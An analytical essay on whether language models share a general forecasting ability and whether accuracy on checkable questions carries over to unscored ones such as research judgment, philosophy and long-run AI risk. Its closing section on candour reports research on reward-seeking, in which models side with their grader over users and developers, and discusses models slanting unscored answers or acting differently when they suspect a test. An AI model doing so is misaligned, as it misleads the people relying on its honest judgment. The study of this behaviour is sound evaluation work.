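*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tests whether progress over time explains the factor. It fits a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, then correlates how much better or worse each model did than expected for its release date. The trend accounts for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. With the trend removed, all ten correlations among the five core benchmarks are still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component explains 77% of the variation, down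 from 90%. Progress over time therefore doesn't explain the whole factor. Some of what remains may be differences in model size, since a developer can release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one will usually be better at everything.

The core set has only 19 models. If they were independent, a correlation of 0.71 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.88. They aren't independent, because models from one developer share training data and methods, and different developers train on much of the same internet text. If the 19 models provided only as much information as eight independent ones, the interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.94. The ten positive correlations all come from the same 19 models, so they aren't ten separate confirmations. A factor probably remains after detrending, but this result can't establish its size.

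The paper also removes the general factor and interprets the average remaining correlation, −0.24, as a sign that models trade one ability against another. But the average would be about −0.25 with or without trade-offs, because subtracting a factor that affects five tests equally leaves five remainders that add up to about zero. If each remainder has variance v and each pair has covariance c, then 5v + 20c = 0, which gives a correlation of c/v = −0.25. Individual pairs are more informative. The remainders for competition mathematics and graduate-level science, the two tests in the paper's reasoning cluster, correlate at +0.59.

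### How closely forecasting follows general capability

More capable models are usually better forecasters. Karger and colleagues found that 2024 models' Brier scores on ForecastBench correlated at −0.68 with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and at −0.67 with the logarithm of the computing power used to train them. The correlations are negative because a lower Brier score is better. Each measure accounted for a little under half of the variation in forecasting accuracy.

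Differences in search ability don't fully explain this. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions on subjects including court cases, hurricanes and diplomacy. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with a Brier score of 0.134, followed by GPT-5 at 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.179. Gemini 3 Pro worked from research that GPT-5 had gathered, so it must have beaten GPT-5 because of how it used that research or what it already knew.

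In the first four Metaculus bot tournaments, the choice of language model mattered more than anything else. By autumn 2025, 34 of 39 bot-makers who answered a survey were using a leading model. Differences in scores then began to depend more on the software around the model, and the five best bots beat simple bots using the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus estimated that good software improved scores about as much as nine months of progress in the models. The importance of the model therefore depends on how much the entrants' models differ, just as a test's reliability depends on how much the people taking it differ.

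These results show that capability helps with forecasting, as it does with most difficult tasks. To find out whether models also have a separate forecasting skill, researchers need the same models' scores on several kinds of forecasting questions and on an independent measure of capability.

### Forecasting simulated worlds

The closest thing to such a study is *ForecastBench-Sim*, in which Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to forecast events in three computer simulations: a city simulator based on the original SimCity, a strategy game with five competing civilisations, and an epidemic model. They ran each simulated world to a certain point, paused it and wrote a text report on the situation. The models read the report and forecast what would happen next, for example whether a civilisation would be at war by a certain turn.

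The researchers then ran each world forward 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happened in 700 of those runs, its true probability was about 70%. A model that forecast 60% had an error of 0.1 squared, or 0.01, regardless of what happened in any single run. Scoring forecasts this way removes most of the luck that makes real forecasting records noisy. Because the worlds are new, models also can't copy a crowd or find the answer in their training data.

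The researchers combined nine sets of questions into one score, which correlated at 0.86 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability estimated from many public benchmarks. They also calculated a separate score for each simulator and correlated these scores with one another before and after adjusting for the index.

| Pair of simulators | Correlation | After adjusting for general capability |
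|---|---|---|
| City and strategy game | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| City and epidemic | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Strategy game and epidemic | 0.68 | 0.14 |

The last column gives partial correlations, which estimate how closely two scores would agree among models with the same general capability. If x and y are the two scores and z is the index, the formula is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

For the city and epidemic simulators, r_xy is 0.76, and the two scores correlate with the index at 0.87 and 0.79. The formula gives (0.76 − 0.69) / 0.30, or about 0.24. Most of the correlation between the two scores therefore reflects differences in how capable the models are.

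The three remaining correlations are positive, as one would expect if there were a separate forecasting skill, but with 24 models all three 95% intervals include zero. The widest is for the city and the epidemic, from −0.22 to 0.69. The index is also an imperfect measure of capability, and any part of general capability it misses will look like forecasting skill, just as a second noisy intelligence test can appear to measure something new.

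Luck explains little of the differences in the models' rankings between simulators. When Lee and colleagues split each simulator's worlds into halves, the models' rankings on the two halves correlated at 0.94 for the city, 0.85 for the strategy game and 0.86 for the epidemic. Correcting for this noise raises the three correlations in the table's middle column to about 0.87, 0.80 and 0.74. The simulators therefore test largely, but not entirely, the same abilities.

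### One habit that helps and hurts

Scores on the nine sets of questions are less correlated with each other than the three simulator scores are. Their 36 correlations average about 0.37, which would mean a first component explains about half the variation, but two are negative. In the strategy game, models that did well on rare events tended to do badly on moderately likely ones (correlation −0.70).

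This result has a simpler explanation than separate skills. The rare events had an average probability of 2% and the others 50%, and models that gave low probabilities to one group also gave low probabilities to the other. Suppose two models have no information about the game, and one gives every event a 15% chance while the other gives every event 35%. On an event with a true probability of 2%, their squared errors are 0.017 and 0.109, so the first model does better. On an event with a true probability of 50%, the errors are 0.123 and 0.023, so the second does better.

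The models knew very little about the subject. On events of middling probability, their forecasts correlated at only 0.19 with the true probabilities, and no model beat a rule that used the frequency of similar events in other games. When a subject is too hard for every forecaster, the scores mainly measure whether each one tends to give high or low probabilities. In a study of real topics, researchers could likewise mistake a habit of saying "no" for expertise in subjects where little happens.

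### Do simulated skills predict real forecasts?

Lee and colleagues compared their combined score with three tests on real events. It correlated at 0.90 with Metaculus's FutureEval and at 0.86 with Prophet Arena, which uses live prediction-market questions, but at only 0.37 with ForecastBench. After they adjusted for general capability, the correlations were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25 respectively, and again every interval included zero.

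The disagreement with ForecastBench is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 17 models had scores on both tests and six of the eight most capable models in the study were missing. The 95% interval for the unadjusted correlation runs from −0.22 to 0.82. The published figures imply that, among those 17 models, ForecastBench scores correlated at about 0.62 with the capability index, so general capability predicted ForecastBench scores better than skill in simulated worlds did.

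The simulations also leave out much of what makes forecasting world events difficult, such as deciding which news to trust. Most models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so the ranking might differ at higher settings. Even so, this study gives the clearest evidence so far that models' forecasts share a factor, and that most of this factor is general capability.

### Accuracy by topic

Language models' scores on real forecasting questions differ greatly between topics. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on 25 questions in each of six categories. The models first answered without outside information, then with up to ten news extracts published before the question was created. The table shows the four models' average results.

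| Category | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

News improved models' forecasts on finance and sports questions and worsened them on entertainment and technology questions. One question was whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. A model correctly answered no without news, but switched to yes after reading headlines about a possible increase. Another question was whether applications would open in March for MATS, which the model at first correctly took for an academic programme. The news extracts were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model changed its answer to fit the trucking show.

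All four models did worse on finance than on geopolitics, but this is evidence of subject-specific skill only if their ranking also changes between topics. Twenty-five questions are too few to test for such a change, because each question moves a score by 4 percentage points and the standard error for a model that is right 60% of the time is about 10 points.

The study's Brier scores are less trustworthy than its accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of geopolitical questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had always matched its answers, each correct answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not have exceeded 0.34. The model may sometimes have stated its confidence in its answer, which the study then scored as the probability of "yes".

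### Models that make the same mistakes

Models may also score alike because they make the same errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved questions from Metaculus. For each forecast, Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 or 0) from the stated probability. The resulting errors correlated at 0.77 on average between models, and at 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models probably knew. Spiro concludes that the three models work as a single forecaster with noise added.

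That conclusion is too strong, because both models' errors are calculated from the same outcomes and so can correlate even when the forecasts don't. Suppose 30% of events happen and two forecasters give probabilities unrelated to each other and to the events, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The variance is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, for the outcomes and 0.0625 for each set of forecasts. The errors then correlate at 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.0625), or 0.77. Spiro contrasts the models' result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but the comparison is fair only if the human studies calculated errors on yes-or-no questions in the same way.

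Errors in the same direction are better evidence. All three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. In the city simulator, all 24 models that Lee and colleagues tested overestimated the chance of rare events, with average forecasts between 5% and 30% for events whose average probability was 1.5%. These errors don't depend on how the events happened to turn out, since the researchers knew the true probabilities.

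Another shared error appeared in both a simulation and real data. Lee and colleagues asked models for a number that the outcome had only a 25% chance of exceeding. In the strategy game, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded that number 56% of the time. When 28 models forecast historical American measles cases 20 weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' number 82% of the time. All 28 models set the number too low. Models seem to underestimate how far a growing quantity can grow, in subjects as different as epidemics and strategy games.

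Similar training probably explains part of this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. With four options, two models would agree a third of the time if their errors were random. Agreement is higher among models from the same developer or with the same basic design, and also among more accurate models. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so capable models may agree on them without having learned them from a common source.

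Shared mistakes don't change the models' rankings, but they limit the benefit of averaging several models' forecasts. If three models each overestimate an event's probability by 10 percentage points, their average is also 10 points too high.

### Does training on forecasting carry over?

Training experiments can test for a shared ability more directly than correlations can. A developer can train a model on one kind of forecast, leave everything else unchanged and see what else improves.

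Developers have trained several small models on questions with known outcomes, rewarding them for accurate probabilities. One of them, Foresight-32B, had a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions it had not trained on, compared with 0.211 for a model seven times its size that had no such training. So training improves forecasts on new questions, at least when they are very similar to the training questions.

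OpenForecaster, another small model trained this way, comes closer to testing transfer. Its calibration reportedly also improved on general benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. This suggests models can learn something general about expressing uncertainty, but what they learn may be fairly simple. Metaculus improved its bots' Brier scores by 0.016 by applying one formula to all their probabilities, with no new reasoning about any question. A model that learned to be less extreme would similarly be better calibrated everywhere without becoming better at judging evidence.

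A stronger test of shared judgment would measure discrimination. For example, researchers could train a model only on economic questions, then test whether it got better at telling which ceasefires would hold. A formula that adjusts the model's probabilities but keeps them in the same order couldn't explain that improvement, because it wouldn't change which ceasefires the model ranks as more likely to hold.

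Work on time series suggests that some forecasting ability comes from more general training. *Forecasting Emerges from Auto-Regressive Pretraining* studies Qwen3-0.6B, a small model trained to predict the next piece of text. Without changing the model, the researchers used a linear formula to turn its internal states into sequences of numbers that resembled real time series and gave usable forecasts. When they then trained models on numerical data, those already trained on text improved immediately, while those starting from random settings made little progress at first. Predicting text and predicting numbers therefore share some internal computation, at least in this model. But continuing a pattern is only part of forecasting, and the result doesn't show that the same computation helps predict the outcome of a court case or an election.

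Gains on one measure can also fail to carry over to a closely related one. Metaculus used an automated process to find a prompt that brought a model's forecasts closer to those of its human community. In a live tournament, however, the new prompt averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original. Lee and colleagues suggest training models on simulated worlds, which can supply unlimited questions with known probabilities, but they have not yet tested whether this improves forecasts of real events.

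### How to test for a factor across real topics

No one appears to have published a factor analysis of language models' forecasts by real-world topic, but ForecastBench's public data would allow one. According to Karger and colleagues, the project releases models' forecasts along with the questions and outcomes, and sorts the questions by subject. Its question sources include a database of armed conflict, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia.

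To test for a shared factor, researchers would first leave out every forecast made with a market price in the prompt, because copying that price would produce a general factor, as copying can in human tournaments. They would then compare models on the same questions within each topic and check how reliable the scores are.

A reliability check should compare scores from different months rather than from random halves of the questions. Share prices tend to move together, so a model that tends to predict rises will do well on many questions at once in a month when the market rises. Random halves would both include that month, so the model would score well in both and its luck would look like skill. ForecastBench also asks for forecasts of the same data series at up to eight dates, and these are not independent tests.

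The next step would be to adjust models' forecasting scores for release date and for performance on benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. If the adjusted scores still correlated across subjects, for example between armed conflict and interest rates, models would have a shared forecasting skill beyond general capability. If the correlations vanished, general capability would explain the original correlations. If scores on conflict and elections correlated with each other but not with scores on economics, the skills would be more specific to subjects.

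Principal components alone would not be enough to tell whether forecasting scores reflect one general ability or several correlated topic abilities. *AI Cartography* (2026) recommends confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers state beforehand which scores each ability should affect and then test whether the data fit. It also corrects for the fact that related language models are not independent cases. For forecasting, researchers would compare the two explanations on rounds they had not used to fit either one.

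The main obstacle to answering this question is the small number of models. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) examined whether a difficult exam's eight subjects measured different abilities. Its data, from 29 models and 428 questions, could not support a confirmatory analysis of individual questions, so it correlated models' accuracy between pairs of subjects and simulated models with separate abilities. Researchers could do the same with forecasting topics, using simulated data to check whether their method would detect separate skills if they existed.

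ForecastBench has hundreds of entries, but many are the same models with different prompts. With 24 independent models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant; with 100, about 0.20 is enough. After adjusting for capability, the correlations between simulators were 0.14 to 0.43, so a study of real topics would probably need closer to 100 distinct models than 24. More questions would make each model's score more precise, but they can't make up for having too few models.

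## Does accuracy on checkable questions carry over to questions that cannot be checked?

A factor analysis of ForecastBench could show whether skill at forecasting wars carries over to forecasting interest rates, because both kinds of forecast can be checked against outcomes. Many of the forecasts that governments and researchers most want can never be checked, or can only be checked too late. For example, nobody will know before 2100 whether a 3% estimate of human extinction by that year was reasonable, and there is no way to observe what a rejected policy would have done.

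The argument for trusting a good forecaster on such questions has four premises:

1. The forecaster is accurate on questions that people can score.
2. This accuracy comes from a general ability to judge evidence.
3. The ability also works on questions that people can't score.
4. The forecaster states its honest conclusions.

If all four are true, people should give weight to the forecaster's answers on long-run risks, the effects of policies, research plans and even philosophy.

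The best AI systems meet the first premise on ordinary questions, at least by human standards, but those standards are modest. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, points out that someone could match the superforecasters' ForecastBench score of 68.9 by giving 68.9% to events that all happened and 31.1% to events that all didn't, which is much better than guessing but far from certainty. The second premise is only partly established, since general capability seems to account for most of what models' forecasting scores have in common.

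### What a good record predicts

Let r be the correlation between ability on checkable questions and ability on another kind of question. If we measure ability in standard deviations from the average, a forecaster's expected ability on the other kind is r times their ability on checkable questions. The table shows what this implies for someone 2.5 standard deviations above average on checkable questions, assuming abilities follow a bell curve.

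| | r = 0.3 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected standing on the other questions | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Chance of being above average | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| Chance of being better than a randomly chosen forecaster | 71% | 96% |

These figures apply if 2.5 is the forecaster's true ability. If 2.5 is instead an observed score with a reliability of 0.84, the expected standings fall to about 0.69 and 1.83.

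Neither column shows how accurate the average forecaster is. If the average Brier score on a subject is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.02, a forecaster two standard deviations better than average scores 0.26, which is still worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% to every question.

Lee and colleagues found something similar in a simulation. In June 2026, they published an earlier version of the study described in the previous section, set entirely in Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Models read a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and forecast events up to turn 270. Across nine models examined closely, the average Brier score was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.287 for events 150 turns ahead. At the longer range, the average model would have done better by always answering 50%. The models answered questions about turn 60 itself almost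 perfectly, so they could read the reports.

The same study gives a rough estimate of r. Across 30 models, accuracy on forecasts 30 turns ahead correlated at 0.63 with accuracy on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions. The correlation fell to 0.17 at 150 turns and was 0.48 at 210. With so few models, the correlation at 150 turns could plausibly be anywhere between −0.20 and 0.50, so the dip may be chance. For all time ranges combined, the correlation was 0.43, which would give our forecaster an expected standing of about 1.1.

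Long-range forecasts in the game also underestimated how low a civilisation's treasury could end up. Models had to name an amount that the treasury had only a 10% chance of ending up below. At 180 to 210 turns ahead, about half of the treasuries ended up below that amount. A model with this fault would understate the risk of collapse, which is what people asking about long-run risks most want to know.

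Nobody can calculate r for questions that have no answer, so researchers have to guess it from questions like these, where the answer exists but the forecaster can't see it.

### The General Factor of Correctness

Scott Alexander discussed a broader version of the problem in *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015). If such a factor existed, people who were right about one controversial question would tend to be right about unrelated ones, and someone who knew no economics could choose between economists by checking their views on archaeology. Alexander's example is the theory that people settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, which most experts once dismissed and now accept. He suggested, "sort of joking, but also sort of serious", that perhaps one should take investment advice from economists who believed the theory early, because they would have shown that they could find the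 truth among competing claims.

Being right on one question would be very weak evidence of being right on another. Scores on single forecasting questions correlate at only about 0.05. If the correlation were the same for two controversial questions that half of people get right, someone who was right about archaeology would have a 52.5% chance of being right about economics. Being right on nine questions out of ten would raise the chance on an eleventh to about 64%, if people's underlying chances of being right follow a beta distribution (a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1). Even 64% is probably too high, because the 0.05 comes from tournaments in which most questions were about a single subject, world affairs.

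Alexander worried that the factor would turn out to be something familiar. It could be a habit of always agreeing with expert consensus, which makes people right about most things but unable to tell us anything the experts haven't. It could also be intelligence or education. It could come from a minority who believe in Bigfoot and astrology and are wrong about nearly everything, while among everyone else being right on one subject doesn't predict being right on another. Or it could be calibration, which people can improve with practice but which may have little to do with finding the truth in a dispute.

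Alexander suggests addressing the first worry by scoring people only where they disagree with the consensus. ForecastBench's market questions allow a similar test, since the market price is a consensus. After correcting for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found none who beat the market price by a statistically significant margin. The worry is greater for language models than for people because the models' training data contain the expert view on almost every subject. A model that repeats those views will seem to have good judgment on every subject, but it won't help where experts are divided or wrong.

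The essay offers only weak evidence for something more than these familiar traits. In a survey of readers of the website LessWrong, Alexander found that calibration correlated at 0.13 with belief in global warming, independently of IQ, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. He also wrote that Good Judgment Project forecasters beat CIA analysts by as much as 30%, citing a claim that Leech and Yagudin later rejected. He recognized the main gap in the project's evidence, its restriction to international affairs, and wanted the same people to forecast sports, industry trends and the results of space probes.

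Readers of the essay debated whether being right is the correct measure of judgment. One pointed out that Aristotle proposed a southern continent on poor grounds, while the explorer Matthew Flinders dismissed the idea in 1814 after many voyages had failed to find one. Flinders was wrong, but he arguably had better reasons. Others replied that he shouldn't have been confident, because so much of the far south was unexplored. Knowing the answer to a single question therefore isn't enough to tell who reasoned well. Tournaments address this by averaging results over hundreds of questions, which is impossible when none of the questions resolves.

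### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Organisers can score the forecast only if the condition comes true. If they ask 500 questions whose conditions each have a 20% chance, they can score about 100.

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around November 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The models seemed not to have fully understood what a conditional question was. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They would not guess whether current systems were better than the average smart person at such questions, but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a larger test. Several forecasting companies,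 including FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, offer conditional forecasts to customers.

Alexander doesn't give the size of the drop, and the systems tested were much weaker than today's. Still, these questions were about the same world as the ordinary ones and differed mainly in being conditional. If such a small change noticeably reduced accuracy, there is little reason to assume that accuracy will carry over to philosophy.

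Conditional questions can also connect a distant outcome to nearer events. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. It asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then looked for earlier events that would change that probability. The institute reports initial evidence that these interviews produce more informative questions than the usual methods.

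In a hypothetical example, someone puts the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance of some warning sign by 2030 at 30%. They say their extinction estimate would rise to 20% if the sign appeared and fall to about 6% if it didn't, which is consistent because 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 6% is about 10%. In 2030 we will find out whether the sign appeared, which tests the 30%, but we still won't know whether the new extinction estimate is right. A forecaster could therefore do very well on every near-term question like this and be badly wrong about what the answers imply for extinction.

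### Causal questions

Someone deciding how to vote wants to know whether a Democratic victory would harm the economy. A forecast of the economy conditional on that victory can mislead them even when it is perfectly accurate, because a bad economy may be the reason the Democrats win.

For example, suppose that the economy has a 50% chance of being bad in an election year. The Democrats win 70% of the time if it is bad and 30% of the time if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has an 80% chance of still being bad the next year, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. The correct conditional forecasts of a bad economy are then:

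after a Democratic win: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

after a Republican win: 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%

The forecasts differ by 24 percentage points even though the winner has no effect. The difference disappears if the forecaster compares the parties with the current economy held fixed. The chance is then 80% for both parties if the economy is bad now and 20% for both if it is good.

Alexander describes how AI might extend this method to many variables. Ten yes-or-no facts about the present produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. The method still depends on including the facts that matter, and nobody has published a study of how well it works. FutureSearch says it has no fully general solution. It makes causal forecasts only when a specific person is about to make a decision that is hard to reverse and has told the forecaster the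 context. If the forecaster knows what the decision-maker knows, learning the decision gives the forecaster less new information about the world. FutureSearch worries most that customers will mistake a conditional forecast for a causal one.

In the real world, we can't observe what happens both with and without a change. Lee and colleagues used the strategy game Freeciv because they could copy a saved game, change one thing and play on. In one experiment they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they gave it 500 gold. They asked models for forecasts with and without telling them about the change, then compared both sets with what happened in the changed game. All nine models did better when told about the change, with Brier scores improving by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

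A model's forecasts can improve in this way even when it misjudges the effect. Suppose the gold raises the chance of some event from 40% to 45%, and a model forecasts 25% without information about the gold and 50% with it. The second forecast is much closer to 45%, so the expected Brier score improves by about 0.04. But the model has estimated an effect of 25 points when the true effect is 5. A minister who used such forecasts to choose between policies would greatly overrate this one.

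In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the nine models, scored 0.169 on the republic questions with no condition and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing. When the condition described the real switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, worse than always answering 50%. Since conditional wording alone didn't hurt its score, the problem was something about the change itself, perhaps because the model expected a republic to matter far more than it does in the game. Lee and colleagues call these experiments demonstrations, and the experiments are too small to establish how good models are at causal forecasting. But they do show that a model can score well on ordinary questions about a world and very badly on questions about the effect of a change to it.

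### Judging research

In tournaments, entrants are given a precise question and answer with a number. Good general judgment also includes deciding which questions are worth asking, and a forecasting score doesn't measure that. Researchers need this judgment when they choose between projects, and several tests in 2026 examined whether models have it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for random guessing. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the gap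 between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, but most models' scores are not clearly different from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

These labels record what experts preferred, and nobody carried out the projects to see which was better. A model with better judgment than the experts would therefore lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them. The experts also often disagreed with one another, with an estimated agreement of only 53% before discussion. Agreement reached 77% after Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences that researchers felt strongly about and the pairs with a gap of at least two points. These problems don't adequately explain scores near 50%, though, because good judges should agree more often than not on the clearest cases. A commenter on the forum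 post about *TASTE* made the better objection that neither the researchers nor the model had a proper chance to judge the proposals. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web.

Models do far better when they can run experiments to check whether they are on the right track. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight machine-learning problems, with at least two experts on each. The model or person decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, so coding skill made no difference. Everyone had 40 hours on one graphics processor. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert on each problem using less computing time, by a factor of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and at about a thirtieth of the cost. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems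 with quick, easily verified results, and they note that this may make models look better than they would on other research.

The two tests used mostly different models and measured different things, so they don't prove that feedback explains the whole contrast. However, two other tests, of choosing what to study, support the same conclusion. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals using only literature available in 2025. They chose much the same tasks and methods as the papers that researchers published in 2026, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Matching what a field did next may only measure agreement with consensus, as Alexander feared, so experts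 also rated proposals without knowing who wrote them. The AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers on expected success, and those with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so the experts, at least, did not think that the models had found good directions that everyone else had missed.

### Philosophy and other arguments

Experiments may never settle philosophical questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of reasoning about such subjects. The largest, which makes up 60% of the index, has models rate 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and compares their ratings with those of human experts. Another has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mostly about situations where someone can predict the model's behaviour or the model deals with copies of itself.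 The third checks whether a model's answers are logically consistent.

In August 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100. Random guessing scores 0, and the researchers estimate that noise in the human ratings limits the highest achievable score to about 91. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024. On the decision theory questions, which have definite answers, Fable 5 gets 98% right.

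Models can evidently do much of this work, but one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments. A high score on that part therefore means agreeing with Cooper, though Cooper's ratings were close to other experts' on the arguments that several people rated. The models also rank differently here than they do at judging research. Opus 5 was the best model on this index, above Fable 5, but scored near chance on *TASTE*, where Fable 5 came first. *TASTE*'s margins of error are wide enough for this to be partly luck. But if skill on one kind of unscored question is a poor predictor of skill on another, a record of forecasting elections can hardly predict both well.

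### Substitutes for outcomes

When a question has no outcome, researchers can still look for signs of bad forecasts, the simplest of which is contradiction. A forecaster who gives a war a 20% chance and a war that also causes a famine a 30% chance must be wrong about at least one. Cooper and colleagues have nearly 14,000 model-generated checks for such contradictions, and their index uses the 567 that they verified by hand.

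Fixing a contradiction can improve forecasts whatever happens. Someone who gives 40% to an event and 40% to its not happening has a total squared error of 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, on the two forecasts. If they raise both to 50%, the total is 0.50 whether or not the event occurs. But this gain of 0.02 is tiny compared with the error a consistent forecaster can make. A person who gives 10% to the event and 90% to its not happening passes the check, and has a total error of 1.62 if it happens. Answering 50% to everything also passes both of the checks described here. Consistency is therefore much weaker evidence for a model than inconsistency is against it, and Cooper and colleagues accordingly treat inconsistency as a reason not to trust a model on a set of questions.

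Intersubjective scores, which reward closeness to other people's forecasts, predicted accuracy well in the Good Judgment Project, but they fail when the crowd is wrong. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. A forecaster who also said 2.3% would have had a squared distance of zero from their forecast, and one who said 60% would have had a squared distance of 0.33. When AI won gold, the first forecaster's Brier score would have been 0.95 and the second's 0.16, where lower is better.

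A forecaster's intersubjective score would also depend on which crowd the organisers chose. On extinction risk, for example, experts and superforecasters disagreed even after months of discussion. A crowd of language models would be worse, since models often err in the same direction. In the city simulator, all 24 models overestimated rare events, so a model that estimated them correctly would have disagreed with all the others.

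A self-resolving market pays traders according to the market's own later forecast. Traders state probabilities in turn, the market closes at a random time, and the organisers pay most of the traders by how close they came to the final forecast. The final trader has seen everyone else's forecasts and so should know the most. Write p for a trader's forecast and Z for the final one. The trader's expected squared error is:

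(p − the trader's expectation of Z)² + the variance of Z

The best p is therefore the final forecast the trader expects. If later traders are honest and make good use of what earlier traders knew, this equals the trader's own belief, because anyone who expects good evidence to raise their forecast should already have raised it. Honest forecasting is then the trader's best strategy, even though nobody ever learns the answer.

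Honesty is a trader's best strategy only while traders expect it from each other. If they all expect the market to end at 90%, each does best by saying 90%, whatever they believe. In an ordinary market, such a group would lose money if the event didn't happen, but here the payoffs don't depend on the event. Copies of one language model might be especially prone to this, since each could easily predict the others' answers without discussing the question.

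### Ability and candour

A forecaster may know the right answer and give a different one. On checkable questions, a proper scoring rule removes the incentive to do so. When a question cannot be checked, someone has to grade the answer by other means. If the grader believes a risk is 5% and rewards answers close to 5%, a forecaster who believes it is 40% does best by saying 5%.

Developers train language models by grading their answers, and for many open-ended questions the grader is a person or another model. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether such training can teach models to please the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from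 later in the run sided with the grader more often.

That experiment shows how the fourth premise could fail while the first remained true, although it was not about forecasting and doesn't show that today's commercial forecasting systems slant their answers. A model that optimized for its grade would forecast elections as accurately as it could, because the outcome would determine the grade. Asked about the long-run risks of AI, it might give whatever answer its graders had tended to like. Its forecasting record would look the same as an honest model's, no matter how many elections it forecast.

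Some users think they already see this tendency, though the example here is one commentator's impression rather than a measurement. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but unwise, and very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended.

Evaluators could test whether a model is candid by asking it questions that they can check but that it has reason to think nobody can. For example, they could ask about an unpublished archaeological find, telling the model in half of the trials that the answer will soon be public and in the other half that it has been lost for good. An honest forecaster would give the same probability in both cases. A difference would be a reason to doubt all of the model's unscored answers. The test would be less useful if the model could tell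 that it was being tested.

The candour of the companies that own the systems is also a concern. Harford observes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future as well as describe it, and that some of the world's most powerful companies control these systems. If a company slanted its model's election forecasts, the results would eventually expose it, but it could slant forecasts about the effects of regulating AI in 2060 with much less risk of being caught.

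### How far to trust the answers

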